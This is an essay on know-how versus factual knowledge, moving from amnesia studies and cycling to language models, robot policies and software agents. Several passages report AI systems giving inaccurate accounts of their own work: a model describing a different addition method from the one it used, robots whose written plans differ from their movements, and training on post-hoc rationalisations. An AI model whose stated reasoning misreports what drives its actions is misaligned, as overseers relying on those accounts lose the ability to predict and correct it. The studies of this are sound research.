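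The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in ball games. Players about to catch a ball flick their eyes ahead of it, although they believe they watch it all the way. An intellectualist can reply that they also have a true belief about their method, in the sense that they are disposed to act in ways that would succeed if the method worked. Cyclists who deny that they countersteer would then also believe that they do. But if a cyclist would sincerely deny this belief and shows it only in her riding, it is very close to what Ryle called an ability.

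### Learning without remembering the lessons

Some of the best-known evidence on the two kinds of knowledge comes from people with amnesia. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of a 27-year-old man's brain, including his hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The patient, whom researchers called H.M., kept most of his older memories and his general intelligence but could no longer retain new facts or events for more than a few minutes.

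In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak describes how the neurologist Brenda Milner tested H.M., a patient with amnesia. She asked him to trace a line between the two outlines of a double-outlined star while seeing the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the hand seems to go the wrong way. Over three days, H.M. became faster and made fewer mistakes, although each time he said he had never tried the task before. On a maze he had to learn by touch, he got faster over 80 trials but never learned the correct sequence of turns.

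Milner reported no comparison group for the star-tracing task, but later researchers included one. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993), in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did, though the patients remembered little of having practised. The patients could also trace a different pattern, so they had learned more than a fixed set of movements. H.M. still had the skill a year later. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues asked 28 patients with amnesia to keep a stylus on a moving target. All 28 learned the task normally, compared with 66 people without amnesia.

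In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the result beyond movement in a paper that took the terms "knowing how" and "knowing that" from Ryle. They asked patients with amnesia to read sets of three words in mirror writing on three consecutive days and again about three months later. Some sets were repeated and others were new. On the new sets, the patients' reading speed improved as much as the comparison group's, and the improvement lasted three months. The comparison group did better on the repeated sets, presumably because they remembered the words. The design separates the skill of reading mirror writing from knowledge of the words that were read.

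Bzdak concludes that H.M. is a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson, since he knew how to do the tasks but did not know, of any way, that it was a way to do them. Part of Bzdak's evidence is that H.M. would deny having done the task before. But someone can know a method without knowing that he has ever used it. While he was tracing well, H.M. could presumably have said "this is a way to do it" and been right. The difficulty for intellectualists such as Stanley and Williamson is to find a fact that H.M. retained overnight.

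Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, answer that H.M. received verbal instructions in every session. He could not have started tracing the star until someone told him what to do with it and the pencil, so his performance depended on knowing facts, even if he soon forgot them. They attribute his improvement to motor acuity, greater precision in carrying out a movement that the person has already selected.

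They are probably right that H.M. needed the facts to begin. But if he heard much the same instructions each day, the instructions can't explain why he did better on the third day than on the first. The dispute is then over whether the improvement counts as knowing better how to trace the star, as Ryle would have said, or only as moving more precisely. Najenson and Fresco (2021) argue in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* that neither side has yet explained what practice contributes to knowledge.

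Two later findings complicate the division between skills and facts. L.S.J., an artist and amateur pilot with amnesia, lost much of her factual knowledge, including which artists had made famous works. But she kept facts related to her own skills in art, music, flying and driving, according to an abstract in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*. So the brain may not store all facts in the same way. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* notes that the automatic process by which people usually correct their movements makes errors worse in a mirror, at least for the first few days, so it is still somewhat unclear how H.M. learned the task.

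### What a written account of a skill leaves out

A good written guide to cycling gives the aim of each exercise, the order of the steps, the cues to look for and the usual mistakes. It may also explain why a method works. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) draws on a theory by Paul Fitts and John Anderson in which a learner starts with explicit instructions and gradually turns them into automatic routines through practice. Text is mainly useful at the start of this process. Ryle held a similar view and called maxims "banisters for toddlers".

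The guide will usually include little about force. "Turn the bar slightly to the right" is vague, and the correct amount depends on the speed, the bicycle and what is in the basket. Few riders could state it as a number, so it has rarely been written down.

Timing is just as hard to describe, and mistakes grow fast. Treat the bicycle and its rider as a weight on top of a stiff rod, one metre above the ground, and suppose that the handlebar is stuck pointing straight ahead. A small lean θ₀ then grows as

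θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/h))

where h is the height of the weight. A lean of 1 degree becomes about 2.5 degrees after half a second and 11 degrees after a full second. A rider who turns the bar correctly but a second late may already be on her way to the ground.

A third omission would remain even if someone wrote down all the forces and times. Suppose that a rider steers into a fall by an angle

δ = aφ + bφ′

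where φ is how far the bicycle is from the lean she wants and φ′ is how fast that gap is changing. A book can contain this equation, and even suitable values of a and b for a particular bicycle at a particular speed. It can't contain φ and φ′ for a ride that hasn't happened yet. The rider gets these from her eyes, her inner ear and the pressure of the saddle, and she needs fresh values all the time.

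Text omits some information only because people rarely write it down. An engineer could fit sensors to a bicycle and print the readings, and a model could learn from the printout. But to correct a movement using feedback, a model has to be connected to what is happening now. If a learner types "I'm falling to the left", a model can give her the right advice, but too late to help.

### A model's own competence

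Ryle counted arguing, joking and literary style as skills, along with cookery and chess. So it is natural to say that a language model knows how to produce text. Like a fluent speaker, it can write a grammatical sentence without first writing out the rules of grammar.

Carroll's pupil is a good argument for this view. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that 221 is 13 × 17, and that a number with such factors is not prime. It still has to infer "221 is not prime" from these sentences, and if the network has no tendency to make that step, adding another sentence about what follows from what may not help. A chain of thought can let a model do more, but it always relies on some competence that isn't written in it.

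It is less certain whether this competence counts as know-how. Ryle distinguished drill, which can teach a circus seal to do tricks, from training, which teaches a recruit to notice and correct his own mistakes. Models do some of this within a conversation, so they are not much like the seal. But many philosophers hold that someone knows how to do a thing only if she can do it intentionally. If models have no intentions, their competence is flexible but is not know-how in this sense.

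Ryle noted that giving good advice also takes the ability to abstract, express and impress, and that a person may have this ability without being any good at the activity itself. A model may well explain cycling better than most cyclists. This is a real skill, which we can judge by whether learners who follow the advice stay upright, but it is a different skill from riding.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes that models have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. It is supposed to be more than behaving as if one followed a rule, which even an empty bicycle does, and less than having the rule written down in a database. Davies sets three conditions:

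- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs have meanings. Questions about where the Eiffel Tower is and the answer "Paris" pass easily.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that concern the same fact produce their outputs by way of a common cause inside the system. A network that had memorised each question separately would fail.
- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs share some property that engages the common cause.

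Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition. A network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern differs between "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical if they are close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

Budding's main evidence for a common cause comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues ran in 2022 on GPT-J, an early open model. They changed some of the weights in a middle layer so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change carried over to most rewordings of the same fact and left most other facts alone, as we would expect if they had altered something that all the rewordings depend on. Budding is rightly cautious about this evidence. The edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected unrelated facts, and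 other researchers found that editing different layers worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the method had located the fact.

Budding's proposal is useful for telling a general rule from a set of memorised answers. But the example is a fact that the model can also state, so the knowledge is tacit only in how the network stores it, whereas Polanyi's cyclist can't put her knowledge into words. A closer parallel to the cyclist is how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers found that the features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume. That looks like a common cause behind many outputs, and when asked how it had done the sum, the model described a different method. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, and these experiments don't require us to say that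 it is.

### Reasons that no one has put into words

Ryle held that if someone knows how to do something, her reasons for acting can always be stated in principle, even if she can't state them herself. On this view, a cyclist can have a reason for turning the bar to the right even if she can't describe countersteering. Ryle treated stating her reasons as the same as explaining why she tends to succeed. But an engineer can also explain why a riderless bicycle stays up, and the bicycle has no reasons. So for the cyclist to have reasons, something more must be true of her than that her success can be explained.

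One difference is that her corrections depend on what she is trying to do. She takes the bend more slowly on wet leaves and more widely with a child on the back, and if she decides to stop instead of turning, she no longer countersteers. Her pupils also adjust to conditions, but they would widen in dim light whether she wanted to turn, stop or go home. Small borrows this example from Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that a person's pupils widen without the person widening them. The rider also knows, without observation in Anscombe's sense, that she is turning left, even if she has no idea what her hands did first.

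Putting reasons into words takes a further skill beyond having them, and failing at it is weak evidence that the reasons are missing. A boxer may only be able to say "this is how I fight a left-hander" and show us. Stanley thinks the boxer has expressed his knowledge by doing this, while Ryle would have said he was exercising it. On either view, the boxer may have a good reason for each step back.

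The same holds for a model's addition. Claude's rough estimate and its last digit were together an excellent reason for answering 95, even though it later described carrying the 1. A researcher can test whether an unstated method responds to the right considerations by changing them, for instance by replacing 59 with 58, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

Such tests can show that a method is sound, but some people also need a stated reason. If a bank refuses someone a loan without telling her why, she can't contest the reason, however good the bank's record of decisions is.

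## Robots that talk and act

A sensible description of how to clean up a spill can still be useless to a robot that has to do the cleaning. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who spills a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, but the kitchen may not have one, or the robot may not be able to use it. The paper's system, SayCan, was an early attempt to let a language model direct a robot. It is now several generations old, but it clearly shows what acting adds to talking, because it estimated separately what was worth saying and what was likely to work.

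### Choosing a step that can succeed

SayCan's robot had a fixed repertoire of short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table, each with a description in words. Before every step, the program gave each skill a score:

score = P(description fits as the next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

The first factor came from a language model, which estimated how likely the description was to come next in a reply to the user. The second came from a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict, from the camera image, whether an attempt would succeed. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, and the program added its description to the text. These steps repeated until the system chose "done".

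Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has spilled coffee and there is no sponge in view:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the sponge" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| "Find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

If the robot used only the language model's score, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying that score by the chance of success leads it to look for a sponge first. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, which gives a score of 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51. Picking up the sponge was a useful step from the start, but the robot needed its camera to tell when to take it.

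The formula counts a failed skill as making no progress and leaves out any harm the failure does, so a 10% chance of smashing a glass lowers the score no more than a 10% chance of missing it.

Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged that it chose the right steps for 84% of them and that the robot carried out 74%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with two for the language model alone.

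In a real office kitchen, the plans were almost as good, with 81% correct, but the robot carried out only 60% of the instructions. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the plans for all 21 instructions were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of the instructions. Small chances of failure add up over a long task. If each skill works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a task that needs five skills succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

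SayCan's record of what it had done could also be wrong. The program added "pick up the sponge" to the text after the robot tried to do so, whether or not the sponge was in the gripper. A new camera image might then lower the next skill's estimated chance of success, but the text would still imply that the robot had the sponge.

### From images and words to movements

A vision-language-action model does without a fixed list of skills. It is a neural network that takes camera images, usually the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction, and outputs movement commands. Developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognise a sponge before it has ever moved one, and then train it on data from robots. The result is a policy, a learned function from observations to actions:

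π(next movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

Two early systems produced movements in different ways. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, wrote each movement as tokens. It divided each dimension of the movement, such as left to right, into 256 steps and output a number for each dimension. If the 256 steps cover 20 centimetres, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, started with random numbers and adjusted them over several rounds until they formed a smooth sequence of movements. Neither method needed words for movements, so a robot could make one that no one had described, such as a particular small twist of the wrist.

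Most of the robot data come from demonstrations, in which a person typically steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands many times a second. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the usual training objective, which is to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible:

loss = −Σ log π(demonstrated movement | what the robot sensed, instruction)

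A manual on carrying cups can include advice to slow down before a turn, but it may leave out how far to turn the wrist when the coffee is close to the rim. A network can learn this from demonstrations, which pair every image with the movement the person made at that moment. However, the demonstrations that Wu and colleagues used included no unsuccessful attempts, so they probably contained few recoveries from serious mistakes. If a policy drifts slightly off course, it may reach a position that no demonstrator was ever in, and its next movement is then likely to be worse.

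A robot can also copy a movement closely without doing what the instruction says. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that developers have not explicitly designed the usual numerical codes for movements to respect the distinctions that words make. Developers assume that a predicted path with only a small error still matches its description. But a gripper that closely follows a demonstration of lifting a cup may knock the cup over if it passes a centimetre too low.

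A robot also has to keep checking the results of its movements. DeepThinkVLA, a model tested in simulation, outputs ten small movements at a time and then processes a new camera image. At 20 movements a second, a robot would go half a second between images, which is long enough to spill a full cup of coffee.

Planning in words or waypoints also takes time. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a real two-armed robot that took longer to generate a plan than to carry it out, so its arms were idle for 71% of the running time.

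### What current robots can do

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are among the leading systems of 2025 and 2026. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, writes reasoning steps before it acts, as Francis (2025) reported in *DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 1.5*. The company's paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model's average progress on tasks was 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.76 with new kinds of instruction and 0.54 when it had to make new kinds of movement. The model's skill with language seems to have carried over to new cases better than its skill in moving, though the two kinds of test may not be equally hard.

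Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a humanoid robot using it succeeded in 92% of tests at unscrewing a light bulb but in only 36% at screwing one in. Reversing the steps and the direction turns written instructions for unscrewing a bulb into instructions for screwing one in. But physically screwing a bulb in is much harder than unscrewing it, because the hand has to line up the thread first.

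Parada (2026) announced the newest version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. It combines a model that plans with one that controls movement. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that humanoids using it assembled car parts in several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. This figure is the company's own and comes from repetitive work in a place designed for it. The model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

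Training a network to control a robot can damage its use of language, because it may use the same weights for both tasks. *ChatVLA*, a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, reported that training on robot data overwrote links between images and words that the network had learned earlier. Mixing image-and-text examples into the training helps preserve these links, and RT-2's developers had also done this.

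The damage isn't inevitable. Wu and colleagues trained π0 to write plans as well as move, and its plans were always correct on familiar tasks. But the plans were short, followed a fixed format, and involved only a few household objects, so the network could have written them even if it had lost much of its general ability.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied Alpamayo, a driving model that writes its reasoning before it chooses a path. On 200 scenes, they compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted a better path even where its written reasoning had not changed or had become worse. This shows that better driving need not bring better reasons, though it doesn't show a general loss of language.

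### When the words and the arm disagree

An embodied chain of thought is reasoning that a robot writes before it moves. Researchers hope that a person can read it, see what the robot is about to do and correct it. But the reasoning in the training examples often comes from a model that writes it after the robot has moved. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), for instance, gives a model a description of a task that a robot has already completed and instructs it to write reasoning consistent with what the robot did. If the robot went left because of a quirk in its training, the model will write a more sensible reason for going left. A policy trained on such examples at first learns to imitate plausible rationalisations, although its movements may still come to depend on the reasoning it writes.

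Wu and colleagues looked at whether robots do what their plans describe. In one case, the model had to put a can of soup and some butter in a basket. It correctly wrote that the next step was to pick up the soup, but then picked up the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, most failures came from the movements rather than the written plans.

Planning is much harder when no one states the task clearly. In *WatchAct* (2026), models had to work out from a video what a robot should do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, produced a successful plan in 36.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for people.

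To make the robot's movements match its plans, Wu and colleagues had the model propose ten sequences of movements for each step. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and GPT-4o compared it with the plan. The robot carried out the first sequence that passed. It succeeded 94–97% of the time on familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, it succeeded 45% of the time, which was still more than 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. The test conditions favoured the method because the robot was itself in a simulation, so the predictions could be very accurate. The method also can't correct a bad plan. If the robot planned to fetch the wrong object, the method would make it more likely to fetch that object.

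Wu and colleagues call this match between plan and result faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of an explanation, because a robot could do exactly what its plan described without using the plan to choose its movements. To find out whether it used the plan, researchers have to change the plan's text and see whether the robot's movements change.

### Changing the plan

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten took place in the same scene, so only the words determined which task the robot should do. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the written plan or in both. "Turn on the stove", for example, might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times and counted how often the robot completed the original task:

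| Instruction | Written plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct plan put back in | 59.3% |

The instruction was equally wrong in the last two rows, but restoring the correct plan raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks. The movements must therefore have depended on the plan's content. This supports an earlier result that Trinh and colleagues cite, in which a robot's success on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% after a person corrected its reasoning.

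The movements depended only partly on the plan. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct plan would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but success remained 38 points below normal. The instruction may have influenced the movements directly, or its conflict with the plan may have disrupted the model's processing. The way the researchers inserted the plan may also have affected the result.

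In the second row, the plan named the wrong object, yet the robot did the right task about three-quarters of the time. A supervisor who relied on the plan to predict the robot's actions would have stopped it needlessly in those cases. In three other sets of tasks, where the plan had less to specify, a wrong plan lowered success by only about 3 to 6 points. So the written plan seems to matter most when the robot can't get the same information elsewhere, much as METR found that chains of thought are most informative when a model needs them.

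That may also explain why written reasoning often has little influence on driving models, since the road already determines much of what a car should do. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that removing the reasoning changed the models' paths only slightly, and turning it into nonsense changed them only moderately. When the written decision and the path disagreed, following the written decision usually gave better results, though not for the Alpamayo models.

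Another test stops the reasoning early. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces a robot to act after only the first i steps of its reasoning and measures how far that action Aᵢ is from the action A it would have chosen after all of them:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The robot took nearly the same action with no reasoning as with complete reasoning, perhaps because its developers had built it on a model that acted without reasoning. A larger distance from that action when the reasoning is cut off partway may therefore show only that interrupted text disrupts the model's output, not that the remaining steps matter.

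*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that longer or more explicit reasoning helps a robot only if it is reliable, relevant to the movement and part of how the policy learns to act. Otherwise, the paper calls it "verbal decoration". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises that the system can explain its approach while it acts. A buyer would need the results of tests like these to know whether such an explanation is decoration.

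### What justifies a robot's act

Foutter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that comes to a fallen tree. The car writes that the tree is blocking the lane, that the next lane is clear and that the line between them is dashed, and then it changes lanes. If these statements are true, they are good reasons for changing lanes regardless of who gives them.

Whether these reasons led the car to change lanes depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different. Foutter and colleagues test this by editing the image. If they remove the tree, the car should drive straight on. If it changes lanes anyway, it was not responding to the tree, even though the tree was a good reason to do so. Like the Chancellor with her sugar tax, the car would have a sound justification that did not explain what it did.

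The car has to be sensitive to the right facts. It should respond to a cyclist in the next lane but not to the colour of her jacket, unless the colour makes her easier to see. If a policy passed many tests of this kind, there would be good reason to say it was acting sensibly even if, like some of Ryle's skilled performers, it couldn't put its method into words.

Outcomes are much weaker evidence about a single act than about many. A car that doesn't respond to a tree may still get past it safely, and a car that responds to everything it can detect may still hit a patch of invisible ice. But if robots assemble 960 of 1,000 parts correctly, a factory manager has a good reason to use them for that job. The success rate still doesn't show whether any one of the 40 failures was a reasonable attempt or a blunder, and it may not hold if the parts or the lighting change.

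Foutter and colleagues also tried to train a driving model to give better reasons. They trained a second network to check that the model's description fitted the scene, that its reasons followed from the description, and that the manoeuvre and path fitted the reasons. Rewarding this consistency made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading model. They acknowledge that an account can pass every check and still be a rationalisation, because the driving model may have worked out the path some other way. The result is encouraging mainly because the altered scenes tested the car's driving as well as its written account.

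The evidence that matters most depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to improve the car needs to know what it responds to, and a regulator also needs a record of outcomes. Someone the car has injured will probably want an explanation in words, but the company should not give her the explanation the car generates until it has tested whether the stated reasons affected what the car did.

### "I am fetching the sponge"

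Suppose a robot says "I am fetching the sponge" while reaching for a cup. Anscombe's question is "Why are you reaching for the cup?" If the cup is in front of the sponge, a good answer is "To get at the sponge." Reaching for the cup is then part of fetching the sponge, as moving an arm was part of pumping water. An engineer can check this answer by moving the cup aside. If the answer is right, the hand should then go straight to the sponge.

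The robot may instead have mistaken the cup for the sponge. In that case, it would also point to the cup if someone asked where the sponge was. Its sentence describes what it is trying to do, but the robot is wrong about which object is the sponge, like a cook who puts salt in the tea because she thinks it is sugar.

The robot may instead identify both objects correctly but still grasp the cup, just as Wu and colleagues' model planned to pick up the soup but took the cream cheese. This is a mistake in performance, like the shopper's, and the robot should change what its hand is doing rather than what it said. A person would normally notice, put the cup down and pick up the sponge. If the robot carries the cup over and says it has fetched the sponge, we have much less reason to treat the sentence as expressing what it was trying to do.

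The sentence may also have no influence on the arm. Suppose a robot's plan says "sponge" but its hand goes to the cup, and still goes there after an engineer changes the word to "plate". Asking the robot why it is fetching the sponge is then pointless, because it was never fetching one. Anyone applying Anscombe's question to a robot's words first needs to know that the words and the movement belong to the same action.

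This is harder to establish when one model talks and another moves. According to Innovation Post, Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks and talks to people, while a separate model carries out the movements. ER 2 also estimates a task's progress from visual input. It picked the correct one of five progress bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, 57.4% of the time. Unlike Anscombe's man at the pump, ER 2 has to observe the arm to find out how the task is going.

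A planning model could give a good reason for fetching a sponge and be unable to say why the robot's hand went to a cup. A manager who has sent someone to fetch a sponge is in a similar position. She knows what she asked for and why, but she has to look to see what he is doing. The model that moved the hand might also be unable to explain the movement.

### Connecting the word "sponge" to a sponge

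In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) tries to explain how a robot's words could be about the things around it. He compares ordinary language programs to people in sensory deprivation tanks, because the programs can only define words by other words. In his framework, hearing "There is a fly here" and seeing a fly lead to the same kind of internal representation, which the robot can also use to guide its movements. The command "Swat that fly!" produces a representation of a goal, and the robot plans movements to reach it.

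According to Roy, a robot's belief that a particular cup is on the table is grounded only if the cup caused the belief, for instance through light reaching a camera, and the belief lets the robot predict how its actions will affect the cup. A robot that expects to feel resistance when it closes its gripper around the cup, and revises its belief if it feels none, meets both conditions. If someone merely tells the robot that there is a cup on the table, its belief may be true but is not directly grounded.

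Roy also treats speech as part of purposeful action. A customer who tells a waiter "This coffee is cold" describes the coffee and may also be asking for a hot one. To respond correctly, a robot waiter would need to connect "this coffee" to the right cup and work out what the customer wanted.

The framework explains well how the word "sponge" could refer to the sponge on the counter. It explains less about what the robot does in saying "I am fetching the sponge", because Roy concentrates on understanding language and leaves out how a robot would produce it. The framework also doesn't fully explain justification. Roy suggests that a robot's true beliefs may count as knowledge where it "can in some sense justify" them, but he models beliefs instead of knowledge. A grounded robot could therefore be right about the sponge without being answerable for what it says about it.

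### The objection that a policy has no intentions

Someone might object that a robot can't be fetching anything in the sense that interested Anscombe, because its policy has no intentions. The policy calculates the next movements from current observations, and it learned to do so by copying people. On this view, the purpose of fetching the sponge belongs to the demonstrators and to the user who gave the instruction.

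The origin of a purpose can't determine whether an action is intentional, since a waiter fetches a coffee intentionally even though the customer wanted it and someone else taught him how. A better version of the objection concerns what an intention does. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention settles what a person will do. The person doesn't keep reopening the question, looks for ways to carry the intention out, and rules out plans that conflict with it. For example, someone who intends to fetch the sponge and finds the cupboard locked looks for the key.

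A policy that only reacts to the latest image seems to have nothing that settles in advance what it will do. It may follow a sponge that someone has moved, because its instruction stays the same, but a guided missile can also follow a moving target. Systems that write plans come somewhat closer. Wu and colleagues' model lists all the steps of a task, the steps it has completed and the next one, and its movements draw on this plan until it writes a new one. DeepThinkVLA rewrites its reasoning after every ten movements, so each plan has less chance to settle what it does later.

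A researcher could test for something like an intention by putting a distracting object near the sponge, locking the cupboard or giving the robot a second task that conflicts with the first. If the robot kept to its plan, looked for another way to the sponge and put off the second task, some state in it would serve much of the function Bratman attributed to intentions. This would not show that the robot wanted a clean table or understood what a promise to clean one would commit it to.

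If the robot has no intentions, "I am fetching the sponge" can still be a useful forecast of its movements, but the user would need a different kind of support for it. The spilled coffee is a reason to fetch a sponge, but to judge whether the sponge will arrive, the user needs to know how often the robot has brought what it said it was fetching.

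## Software agents whose text is also action

A robot that says it is fetching a sponge still has to move its arm. A software agent, which is a language model connected to programs it can operate, acts by writing. The model produces its messages and its commands in the same way, but telling a user "I will delete the old draft" leaves the draft in place, while writing much the same thing in a form that another program treats as a command deletes it.

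### From a line of text to a deleted file

An agent might delete the draft in these steps:

1. A controlling program, which developers call a harness, gives the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as delete_file("old_draft.txt").
3. The harness finds the call in the text, checks its form and runs it.
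4. The operating system removes the file or returns an error.
5. The harness adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

What an agent's text does depends partly on how the harness finds the call. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), models played a game by pressing coloured buttons. A model pressed one by writing, for example, ACTION=green after its reasoning. The harness searched for this pattern and used the last match, so a model could press a button just by mentioning it. If it wrote "ACTION=green looks best, so avoid ACTION=red", it would have pressed red. If the harness found no valid action, it pressed a button at random.

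Davidson thought that people never do more than move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. He still counted pumping water as an action, because moving an arm is pumping water if it brings water up. Likewise, a model may do no more than write a call, but writing the call is deleting a draft if the harness runs it and the file is removed. Writing the same line in a programming tutorial deletes nothing, because no harness runs it.

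A theory of action has something to explain once a harness runs the agent's text. If the agent writes one call and stops, there may be no more to explain than with an automatic door. How the agent responds to the result is better evidence of whether it is pursuing an aim. Suppose a call to open a user's draft returns an error because no file has that name. If the agent then looks for the draft under another name or asks the user about it, it is adjusting what it does to suit an aim, but it is not doing so if it tells the user the draft is gone.

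We give orders to people who can understand and disobey them. A harness only matches patterns and runs code, so it is hard to treat a tool call as an order that a theory of speech would cover. The case for doing so is stronger when an agent passes work to another language model, which can misunderstand the request.

### Calculating one move and making another

Because an agent's reasoning and its commands are both text, researchers can check whether they agree. Schmied and colleagues did this with their button game, a standard problem known as a multi-armed bandit. Each button pays random amounts around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. She has 50 presses, and she has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. A well-known method gives each button a value:

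value = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses)

The second term raises the value of buttons the player has rarely pressed, and an untried button counts as having infinite value. If green gave a reward of 1.41 on its only press, its value is 2.41, but a player following the method will press yellow first if she hasn't tried it, while a greedy player will press green again.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them over 64 games. In 87% of cases, the button with the highest calculated value was the right one. Yet even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is large either way.

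All the greedy mistakes came while some button was still untried, because once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the correct choice are the same. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. They also counted a calculation as correct if the right button had the highest value, so the model may not always have written that it should press that button. In those cases it would resemble Carroll's pupil, who accepts the premises but doesn't draw the conclusion.

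Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller versions of Gemma 2, rewarding them for their winnings in the game. Both came closer to the winnings of a player who always pressed the best button. The smallest version also tried more of the buttons, and a bonus for each new one raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75.

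It is less clear that the training taught the models to act on their reasoning. The researchers measured the gap between calculation and choice only in the 27B model, but they report improvements from training in the smaller ones. Those models may just have learned better default choices. Still, the reasoning seems to have contributed something, because the smallest model, when trained without a chain of thought, barely reached the level it had achieved with one before training.

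### Espoused theories and theories-in-use

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described a similar gap in professionals in *Theory in Practice* (1974). A person's espoused theory is how she says she would behave in a given situation. Her theory-in-use governs what she does, and an observer has to infer it from her behaviour. In an example Argyris later used, a consultant said that if he disagreed with a client, he would first find out what evidence they could both accept. In a taped conversation with a client, he pressed his own view and dismissed the client's. He may have been sincere. Gemma's espoused theory was the formula, but its theory-in-use was closer to repeating what had worked.

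Several studies look for the same gap between the values models endorse and the choices they make. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values such as security, tradition and benevolence. It also asked them to choose among four options, each expressing a different value, in situations taken from 3,000 Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they endorsed and the values they chose was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

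By Argyris and Schön's definition, both parts of this study measured espoused theories, because respondents chose from a list what they would do and never had to do it. The options themselves may also be a large part of why the correlations were low. The average person and the average model chose in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99, so some options were probably better advice than others. If the option that expresses a love of power is usually foolish, even people who love power will avoid it.

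Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that such results depend heavily on the form of the question. They compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with rankings based on the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions and the researchers counted only its firm answers. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an earlier study by Rozen and colleagues with a similar finding about how consistent models' values appear.

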